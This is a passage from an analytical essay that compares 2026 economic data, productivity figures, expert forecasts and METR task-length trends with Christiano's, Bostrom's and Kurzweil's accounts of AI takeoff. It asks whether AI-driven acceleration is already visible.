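US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output would take more than 16 years to double, and Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires a doubling in four. The figure was revised up, reflecting consumer spending and business investment driven by the construction of AI infrastructure, so some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it.

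Productivity is a better measure of the effects of AI use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour grew 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If those businesses employed a quarter of all workers and AI raised their output per hour by 4%, national productivity would rise by 1%, about half a normal year's growth.

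Capability can therefore accelerate for some time while output grows gradually. Companies have to find uses for a new model, check its work and reorganise around it, and they don't do this ten times faster when a model is ten times better on METR's tasks. Max More predicted this kind of lag in 2002. The economic figures are good evidence that no economic takeoff had begun by the autumn of 2026, but they provide little evidence about whether AI research is speeding up inside a few companies.

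### What forecasters make of it

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines minimal AGI, roughly, as an AI that can do the intellectual tasks an ordinary person can. Bostrom's takeoff starts at about that level, so Legg's forecast estimates when a takeoff could start but not how fast it would be.

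Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a similar burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. The analogy between mathematics and AI research is imperfect, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

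Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The evidence on research tasks seems to favour Patel and the economic evidence seems to favour Erdil, but they are forecasting different events. AI could outdo every AI researcher by 2028 and still take until 2040 to automate the rest of the economy.

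### Smooth trend or feedback loop?

Kurzweil can point to the steady doubling time of METR's task lengths during 2026. The earlier bend in the trend also fits his theory, since it coincided with a new method of training models and appeared at each company when that company adopted the method. This looks like one paradigm replacing another. The size of the change is harder for him to explain. The growth rate of METR's task lengths doubled in about two years, while the growth rate in his formula for computing per dollar takes 57 years to double. The formula describes a different quantity, so this doesn't refute it, but nobody could have used it to predict the bend.

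The evidence on research favours Bostrom. If an AI can choose experiments more efficiently than experts, and a better model lets people finish the same research task in about half the time, AI is already adding to what he called optimization power. In his equation, this should speed up progress unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of making progress, also rises. But the doubling time of task lengths stayed at about three and a half months, even though agents did much more of OpenAI's research in October than in March. Recalcitrance may be rising, or the agents' contribution may still be too small to show. Their work may also not yet have reached finished models, which Burtsev's simulations assumed would take half a year.

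The fall in pretraining loss is consistent with both Kurzweil's and Bostrom's accounts. It could be an early effect of AI-assisted research, or the result of OpenAI applying a backlog of human research all at once. More data from OpenAI should help distinguish these explanations, because gains from a feedback loop would continue after a backlog had run out, at least until the loop neared a ceiling. The weak economic figures are also consistent with both accounts, since Bostrom's explosion could begin inside a single project and Kurzweil's curve looks unremarkable until late.

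It will take longer to tell from task lengths whether feedback is speeding up progress. Suppose each doubling now starts to take 13% less time than the one before, as in the earlier model of a software explosion with returns of 1.5. A year from now, the best models would handle tasks 17 times as long as today's, compared with 10 times if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. The accelerating curve would be less than three months ahead of the steady one, and one unusually strong or weak model could hide the difference.
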